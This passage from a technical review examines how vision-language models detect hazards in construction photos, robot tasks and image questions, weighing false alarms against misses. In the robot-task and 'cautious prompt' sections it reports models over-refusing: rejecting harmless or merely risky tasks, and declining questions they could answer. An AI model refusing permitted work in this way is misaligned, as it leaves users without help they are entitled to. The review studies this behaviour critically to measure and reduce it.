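The examples halved the false alarms and doubled the misses. The prompt that began with a search for harm caught nearly every hazard but flagged half of the harmless images. Most of the difference between the two approaches seems to come from how readily the models answered "hazard".

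Indukuri and colleagues tested whether the extra label helps by running their prompts on the 200 emergency pictures from Choi and colleagues. They counted "anomalous" as safe and "anomalous and hazardous" as dangerous. The prompt with only definitions was significantly more accurate than the original two-way question (p = 0.0022). The prompt with examples did badly, so examples that suit one collection of pictures may mislead a model on another.

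The improvement is encouraging, but the separate label may not have caused it. The new prompt also defined a hazard as immediate and realistic, and described safe scenes as including normal human activities. Either change could have stopped a model from reporting carrots as a hazard. Testing the same definitions with and without the anomaly label would show whether the label helped. In addition, the significance test covers only accuracy, which gives a missed emergency and a false alarm the same weight.

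The distinction remains hard for models. Even the best combination, Gemini 3 Flash with examples, got 23% of the labels wrong. Some errors on the emergency pictures came from misperception, which no label can fix. For example, a model mistook ketchup on a person for blood.

### A worker and an excavator in one picture

Some false alarms come from objects that often appear together in dangerous situations. In the excavator study, Zhou made 355 pairs of pictures by pasting the same worker into the same scene, once within reach of the machine and once well clear of it. A third version of each scene had no worker. The right answer is HAZARD for the picture with the worker within reach and SAFE for the other two.

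| Picture | Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers HAZARD | InternVL3.5-8B answers HAZARD |
|---|---|---|
| Worker near the excavator | 85% | 100% |
| Same worker far away | 76% | 100% |
| Worker removed | 11% | 100% |

Qwen's answers depended far more on whether a worker was present than on where the worker was. Zhou measured this with the log-odds of HAZARD over SAFE, a score that is positive when the model favours HAZARD. Qwen's average score was −0.79 without a worker. Adding a worker at a safe distance raised it by 1.48, enough to make the average positive, and moving the worker into the danger zone added only another 0.62. InternVL's score was positive even with nobody in the picture, and adding a distant worker raised it about three times as much as moving the worker closer.

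Distance barely reduced the false alarms. Even in the quarter of far pictures with the most distant workers, Qwen answered HAZARD 66% of the time. Distance did affect Qwen's scores, since the near picture scored higher in 79% of pairs, but the difference was too small to change the answer.

Unedited photographs gave a similar result. Zhou took 70 in which a worker was inside an excavator's operating radius and 70 in which workers were a safe distance from one. Qwen flagged 65 of the violations but also 62 of the safe photographs, so its 93% recall is misleading on its own. If 2% of such photographs showed a violation, about 2.1% of Qwen's alerts would be right, hardly better than picking photographs at random.

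An easier test set can also hide false alarms. Qwen answered HAZARD for only 2% of photographs with a worker and no excavator. If most of the safe pictures in a benchmark lack one or the other, the benchmark would reward the model for detecting that both are present, which has little to do with danger.

Adjusting the threshold didn't help much, since no setting raised Qwen's balanced accuracy on the edited pictures above 0.65, where guessing gives 0.50. Removing detail from the prompt led to more false alarms. When Zhou blanked out the words for the worker and the excavator, Qwen answered HAZARD for every far picture, compared with 88% for the full prompt in the same run. A short, alarming question such as "Is there a struck-by risk here?" may therefore cause more false alarms than one that spells out the dangerous condition.

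Both models are small, and larger ones may account for distance better. Still, the same three versions of a scene would be a good test for any model, and the same method would be a good test for other hazards that depend on position, such as people under a suspended load.

### What a safety judge receives

A robot's safety check faces the same trade-off, but here a false alarm stops the robot. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs robot tasks that need the same movement but differ in whether it is safe, such as putting a power bank on a tray (safe) or on a stove (unsafe). Before the robot acts, a VLM acting as safety judge receives the instruction, the planned type of movement and a camera image, and answers ALLOW or REFUSE. The researchers also ran the judge with the text alone and with the image alone.

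| Judge | Input | Recall on unsafe tasks | False-alarm rate on safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Text and image | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Text only | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Text and image | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Text only | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image only | 0.24 | 0.13 |

With the image alone, one judge defaulted to refusing everything and the other to allowing most of the dangerous tasks. The image was insufficient evidence because the hazard can lie in what the robot is about to do, such as putting a power bank next to a stove.

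Chen and colleagues conclude that recall depends mainly on the text and that the image improves precision. For Qwen3-VL-32B, however, adding the image made the judge less likely to refuse without measurably improving its ability to tell safe tasks from unsafe ones (d′ is about 2.05 with and without the image). An operator who can't accept the additional misses that come with the image might prefer the text-only judge, though a larger test could reveal a benefit from the image that these figures are too coarse to show.

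The results also varied by type of hazard. With text and image, Qwen3-VL-32B caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, but refused 33% of the safe tasks in the fire category. It caught none of the property hazards, such as throwing valuables in the bin. The researchers asked the judge whether the next step "could cause harm", and in one logged answer it treated discarding valuables as harmless. A more alarming prompt would probably lead to more refusals of safe tasks near stoves before it helped the model catch property hazards. Telling the judge that losing property counts as harm seems a better first step, although the researchers didn't test it.

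### Refusing a task that only needs care

A cautious robot can refuse too many tasks even when it identifies the danger correctly. Carrying coffee past a laptop is risky, for example, but the robot can move the cup around the laptop instead of over it. In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on three kinds of task. Some were risky but could be done safely, like carrying the coffee. Others were tasks a robot should always reject, such as putting a metal cup in a microwave, and the rest were harmless, such as moving a cube.

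With an ordinary prompt and a picture of the scene, GPT-4o rejected all 96 unacceptable tasks, but also 78 of the 93 that needed only care and 49 of the 90 harmless ones. The researchers then gave it a set of functions to choose from, one to reject the task and others to specify two objects and a position to avoid, such as the cup above the laptop. With these functions, GPT-4o still rejected all 96 unacceptable tasks and none of the others.

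This is better than shifting the criterion could achieve. A plausible reason is that the functions gave the model a way to record a danger without stopping the task. The model also needed the picture. With the functions but only a written description of the scene, it wrongly rejected 24 of the tasks that needed care and 30 of the harmless ones. The tasks came from only nine scenarios, and the unacceptable ones, like a fork in a toaster, were obviously dangerous. A test with subtler dangers might have shown that the functions reduce recall.

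Newer models have less need for the functions that Sosa Guzmán and colleagues use to correct over-cautious models. In a separate comparison using the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 79.8% of tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.9%, and GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 none. The functions can also make a less cautious model miss more hazards. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 0.7% of the hazards without them and 23.6% with them.

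Chat models can also refuse harmless requests. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Multimodal Language Model Oversensitive to Safe Queries?*, found that certain things in a picture can make a model reject a harmless question, regardless of context. *VSCBench*, by Geng, Li and colleagues, measures both these refusals and unsafe answers, using 3,600 combinations of picture and text that look or read alike but differ in safety.

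### When "cautious" means saying nothing

The word "cautious" can also lead a model to report fewer hazards. To a safety inspector, being cautious means reporting a possible danger, but in instructions to a chat model it often means not claiming anything without good evidence. A model that follows the second meaning could leave out the hazards the user was worried about.

In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) measured how often such an instruction stops models from answering. They gave three models 2,000 questions from each of three general collections of questions about images. The default prompt asked for a concise answer based on the image. The cautious prompt began "You are a safe and cautious vision-language assistant" and told the model to avoid unsupported claims and to decline if the image didn't clearly show the answer. Everything else stayed the same.

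| Model | Declined on VQA-v2, default → cautious | Declined on GQA, default → cautious | Declined on POPE, default → cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 32% | 0% → 28% | 0% → 56% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0% → 13% | 0% → 3% | 0% → 4% |
| Phi-3-Vision | 7% → 44% | 4% → 40% | 6% → 36% |

(The paper labels these figures as percentages but prints proportions, so its 0.32 means 32%. A second table, in which the correct, wrong and declined answers add up to 1, confirms this.)

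Many of the declined questions concerned objects or colours that the same model had described correctly under the default prompt. The figures don't show how many, because they also count questions the model had previously got wrong, where declining was an improvement. With the cautious prompt, Qwen answered 63% of the VQA-v2 questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, so the answers it still gave were usually right. The researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "unclear" and "not visible", which can also appear in genuine answers.

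Gupta and Chakraborty tested whether the models had stopped using the picture by blurring it heavily and measuring how much the score of the first word of the answer changed. The score changed for declined questions as well as for answered ones, so the picture still influenced the output when the model declined. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the instruction made the model stop using the picture. It doesn't prove that the model had the right answer each time, since the picture can also influence the decision to decline.

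Qwen's 56% on POPE is particularly relevant to hazards because POPE asks whether a certain object is in the picture, and often it isn't. A model told to answer only from clearly visible evidence may be equally reluctant to report that a guardrail or a hard hat is missing. Putting "report only what is clearly visible" in an inspection prompt is risky, although no one seems to have tested the cautious instruction on such hazards.

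Declining to answer can still be the right decision if a person then checks the photograph. Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to this check, 30 to stopping work unnecessarily and 100 to missing a hazard. If p is the probability that the photograph shows a hazard, clearing it has an expected loss of 100p, and stopping work has an expected loss of 30(1 − p). If the person is always right, sending them the photograph has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.01 and about 0.97. This advantage disappears if the software records a declined answer as a photograph without hazards.

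## Adding a second reviewer, retrieved rules or an object detector

Better prompt wording can't prevent every missed hazard. A prompt can't supply a second, independent look at the photograph, a regulation that the user forgot to include, or information about a cable that the image encoder failed to pick up. Developers therefore add a second reviewer, a lookup of rules and past cases, or an object detector. These additions work with an unmodified model, unlike training on scene graphs or the attention boost that Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used to recover about half of the hazards that models had seen but missed.

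### A second model that looks for omissions

Shin tested a second reviewer on 24 of the written radiology cases. GPT-4o mini wrote a work-up of the nodule and never mentioned the dangerous finding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received the work-up and the original description of the scan, with an open instruction to flag any critical finding the work-up had left out. A finding counted as reported if either model mentioned it. The report rate rose from 0.00 to 1.00, and repeated runs gave the same result.

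A reviewer that objects to everything would also score 1.00, so Shin ran the same reviewer on 24 similar cases with no dangerous finding. It raised a false alert in three of them (12%). One alert disputed the nodule's category and the recommended follow-up, and the other two flagged a normal or unchanged result as missing from the report. None reported a nonexistent emergency. With so few cases, the true rate of false alerts could be anywhere from about 4% to 31%.

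The test shows that a second review with an open instruction can catch findings missed under a narrow first one, but not that the second reviewer has to be a different model. In Shin's main experiment, GPT-4o mini reported nearly every dangerous finding under the open instruction, so sending it the same case again with that instruction might have worked just as well. The cases were also text, so the reviewer never had to find anything in a picture. If the broken slab under the scaffold is too small to see, a second reviewer with the same photograph may miss it too.

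### When two reviewers find more than one

Suppose that two reviewers each find 70 of 100 hazards, and the inspector keeps everything that either of them reports. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer finds 70% of the 30 hazards that the first one missed:

combined recall = 1 − (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.7) = 0.91

If both miss the same 30 hazards, combined recall stays at 0.70. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between, depending on the correlation ρ between their misses, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 for identical ones. For two reviewers with the same miss rate q,

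combined recall = 1 − [q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)]

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured such correlations for models that judged which of two written answers was better. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three models erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If misses of hazards were correlated as strongly, two reviewers that each had a recall of 0.7 would have a combined recall of only 0.79.

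Choosing models from different companies may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that errors overlapped about as much between models from different companies as between models from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors, but also that accurate models share more of their errors.

A weaker second reviewer can be more useful than a strong one if its errors overlap less with the first model's. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of a leading model and a small open model had a correlation of 0.07. With that correlation, a second reviewer that finds only 50 of 100 hazards would raise combined recall to about 0.83. The weaker model would probably also add more false alarms.

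For photographs, the best evidence comes from *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers removed one essential part from an object in each of 452 real photographs, such as the handlebar of a bicycle, and asked nine current VLMs whether the part was visible. The models noticed between 40% and 70% of the missing parts. All nine missed the same part in 73 photographs, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their misses were independent.

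Accepting a report from any of the nine models would find the other 379 missing parts, or 84% of the total, compared with 70% for the best model alone. It would also mean accepting every model's false alarms. Individual models reported a missing part in 0.2% to 5.8% of the unedited photographs, and together they could do so in up to 24%. Running one model twice is cheaper but usually adds less. Judging by how often two runs disagreed, pooling them would add about 3 to 11 percentage points to the share of missing parts found, depending on the model.

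### Pooling reports or taking a vote

Developers often combine several answers by majority vote, which discards any hazard that only one reviewer flagged. The table shows the difference for reviewers that each find 70% of the hazards, flag 10% of the harmless conditions and make errors independently.

| Reviewers and rule | Hazards found | Harmless conditions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70% | 10% |
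| Two, one report is enough | 91% | 19% |
| Three, one report is enough | 97% | 27% |
| Three, majority vote | 78% | 3% |

Voting is a good way to remove false alarms, but pooling all the reported hazards is better for an inspector who mainly fears misses. Voting also works less well when the models make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

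Reviewers can also become less independent when they read each other's notes. *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (Sriram, Mokaria and Singh, 2026) describes a system that prevents this. In one pass, Qwen3-VL-8B analyzes a site video without any detector results. In another, it receives the detector results but not the notes from the first pass. A final pass compares the two and must have a specific reason to drop a hazard that only the first pass reported.

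This prevents copying, but all the passes use the same model and may miss the same hazards. The evidence is also limited to an informal review of 12 videos by the three researchers. They observed a 12% improvement in precision, which does not measure missed hazards.

### From similar photographs to regulations

Retrieval can supply rules the model doesn't know, but the model still has to recognise the situation they describe. Zhou cites an inspection system that reasoned faithfully from safety rules but identified hazards correctly in only 57% of cases.

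Orooje, Re Cecconi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Construction Safety Hazard Detection with Visual-Language Models*, therefore look up regulations only after confirming a hazard in the photograph. Their system uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that software searches a collection for relevant material and adds it to the prompt. It works in four steps:

1. An image encoder compares the new photograph with a library of 1,040 labelled ones and retrieves the five most similar, along with their hazard labels.
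2. GPT-4V examines the new photograph with these labels and a list of conditions for ten hazard categories. It may confirm a hazard only if it finds an unsafe behaviour, an unsafe physical condition and a failed safeguard or other organisational failure.
3. For each confirmed hazard, the software retrieves the three best-matching regulations for the country or region.
4. A language model writes the report.

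For the scaffold, the first step might retrieve a photograph of another platform without a guardrail, labelled "fall". The second step would look for both the missing guardrail and a worker near the open edge.

The researchers tested nine versions on 260 other photographs with 421 hazards. The table shows seven of those versions. Its figures for false reports are calculated from precision and recall.

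| Version | Precision | Recall | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short open prompt | 0.451 | 0.658 | about 337 |
| Structured prompt, evidence required | 0.612 | 0.703 | about 188 |
| Regulations retrieved before any visual check | 0.721 | 0.746 | about 122 |
| Similar photographs only | 0.950 | 0.898 | about 20 |
| Condition check only | 0.902 | 0.861 | about 39 |
| Similar photographs and condition check | 0.987 | 0.899 | about 5 |
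| Full system with regulations and written report | 0.939 | 0.896 | about 24 |

Adding similar photographs raised F1 from 0.535 to 0.923, the largest gain from any single addition. The condition check alone raised it to 0.881, and the two together reached 0.941, so they mostly fix the same errors. Looking up regulations after the check didn't improve detection. It does give the inspector a rule to cite, although 8.6% of the retrieved regulations were irrelevant.

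The full system made more false reports than the check alone because the language model writing the report sometimes added hazards the check hadn't confirmed. A program that copies the confirmed hazards into a fixed template would avoid this.

Part of the gain may come from telling the model which ten categories the annotators used, rather than from retrieval. The short prompt didn't name these categories, whereas the photograph labels and the condition list both revealed them. None of the nine versions gave the model only the category names. That comparison would have been useful, since Chaudhary and colleagues doubled recall with a list of categories and no retrieval.

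### Whether the condition check costs recall

Requiring three kinds of evidence will probably exclude some real hazards. If a model could confirm each kind for 90% of real hazards, and the three results were independent, only 73% (0.9³) would pass. In the scaffold photograph, a strict check would reject the cable in the puddle if nobody nearby was doing anything unsafe, even though the cable would still be dangerous.

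Yet recall hardly changed when Orooje and colleagues added the check to the similar photographs (0.898 without and 0.899 with). GPT-4V may have applied the rule loosely. In one of the published examples, the system reports a fall hazard from a scaffold but also notes that it observed no unsafe behaviour, a combination the rule should have prevented. The result therefore doesn't show that a strictly enforced check would leave recall unchanged.

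Bad photographs are a bigger concern. The full system's recall fell from 0.935 on clear photographs to 0.772 on blurred ones, while precision stayed above 0.90. The researchers suggest that recall fell because the check withholds a hazard when it can't establish the evidence. Blur would lower recall without the check too, but they didn't test the system without it separately on blurred photographs. They recommend marking such photographs as unfit for automatic assessment and either sending them to a person or retaking them.

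The experiment also included a second pass that was instructed only to delete unsupported hazards from the short prompt's answer. Recall rose from 0.658 to 0.706. Deleting items can't raise recall, so the second pass must have added hazards despite its instructions or worked from different answers. Its result is therefore a poor guide to how deletion affects recall.

### When the library has no similar case

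For 43 of the 421 hazards, none of the five retrieved photographs showed a hazard in the same category. The full system's F1 was 0.744 on these hazards and 0.937 on the others. The library had especially few examples of electrocution, which made up 13 of its 1,674 labelled hazards but 49 of the 421 in the test. The cable in the puddle belongs to this category, so the system could easily retrieve five cases that don't help with the scaffold photograph.

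Retrieving more photographs helps only up to a point. With 20 instead of five, recall rose from 0.896 to 0.903, but precision fell from 0.939 to 0.914. The model also relied more on the labels of other photographs to fill in what it couldn't see. This accounted for 33% of the remaining false reports with five photographs and 52% with 20, according to the researchers.

The library and the test photographs came from the same three public sources, although the researchers made sure that no site appeared in both. A company whose sites look different will probably find fewer good matches in the library.

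### Turning detections into text

An object detector can locate people and machines that a VLM might otherwise miss. *Integration of Object Detection and Small VLMs for Construction Safety Hazard Identification* describes a detector trained to find workers and ten kinds of construction machine. Software numbers the detected objects from left to right and writes their positions into the prompt. For example, "Worker w1: center=0.558,0.518" means that the middle of the worker is 55.8% of the way across the picture and 51.8% of the way down. The VLM receives this text with the whole photograph and the four hazard categories.

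The researchers tested six small VLMs on 1,833 photographs, with and without the detections. F1 rose for every model, by 8.4 to 16.1 points. Gemma-3 4B improved the most and reached the highest score:

| Gemma-3 4B | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 34.5% | 50.6% |
| Precision | 24.5% | 60.1% |
| Recall | 57.0% | 43.7% |
| False alarms per 100 real hazards | about 176 | about 29 |
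| Missed hazards per 100 | 43 | 56 |

F1 improved only because the model raised fewer false alarms, and it missed more hazards than before. The researchers attribute this to the prompt, which directs the model towards the detected objects. A list of workers and machines doesn't mention loose bricks, a missing guardrail or a cable, so it may narrow the task even though the model receives the whole image.

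### When the detector is wrong

The detector found 87.5% of workers and 73.6% of dump trucks in its own test. The VLM can still report a worker the detector missed, because it also has the photograph, but a list of detected objects that looks complete may make it less likely to do so. The study doesn't report separate results for those cases.

A system that discards every hazard without a matching detection, like the driving system of Shriram and colleagues, is more fragile. If the construction detector's errors are independent, it finds both the worker and the dump truck in 64% (0.875 × 0.736) of the scenes that contain one of each. Such a system would therefore discard more than a third of the hazards involving the two before the VLM judged any danger.

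Sriram and colleagues keep detections with a confidence as low as 0.15 and rely on the VLM to reject the false ones. They prompt the VLM to treat a score of at least 0.70 as strong evidence and to check the video to confirm anything below 0.40. This seems sensible for safety work, since the VLM can reject a false detection but may miss an object that the detector left out.

Even a correct detector result doesn't always fix a VLM's mistake. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues gave the nine models a message saying that a detector had failed to find the missing part. On average, the models identified 57.7% of the missing parts when this message came before the question and 66.1% when it came after their first answer, compared with 50.6% without it. The later message also included a request to reconsider, which may explain some of its advantage. Depending on the model, 44% to 85% of the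 original errors remained. The researchers didn't test false messages, so the risk of a mistaken detector misleading a VLM is unknown.

Detectors are also poor at confirming that something is absent. Luo and colleagues searched for the removed parts with three detectors that accept any object name. At its usual setting, the best detector still reported the part in 74% of the photographs where it was missing. Such detectors are therefore probably unreliable for checking whether a guardrail is missing.

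### Delay and cost

Retrieval itself takes very little time. The table uses timings from Orooje and colleagues. Its last row estimates the total time with a second reviewer by doubling the figures for the short prompt.

| Set-up | Seconds per photograph | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 2.12 | 1,080 | 310 |
| Longer prompt with retrieved cases and conditions | 2.54 | 2,460 | 420 |
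| Full system with regulations and written report | 3.62 | 3,740 | 1,030 |
| Two short prompts, one after the other | 4.24 | 2,160 | 620 |

The longer prompt more than doubles the input but adds only 0.42 seconds, including 0.08 seconds to search for similar photographs. Writing the final report adds another 1.03 seconds. An independent second reviewer doubles the cost but adds little delay because it can run at the same time as the first. Shin's reviewer has to wait for the first report. The object detector adds the least time, at 2.5 milliseconds per photograph, but the small VLMs still took more than two seconds each.

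Labelling photographs and checking alerts can cost far more than running the models. The retrieval library needed 1,040 labelled photographs, and the detector needed 10,568. A second reviewer needs no labelled photographs, but people have to spend time checking its false alerts. At Shin's false-alert rate of 12.5%, 1,000 hazard-free photographs would produce 125 alerts, which would take just over four hours to check at two minutes each.
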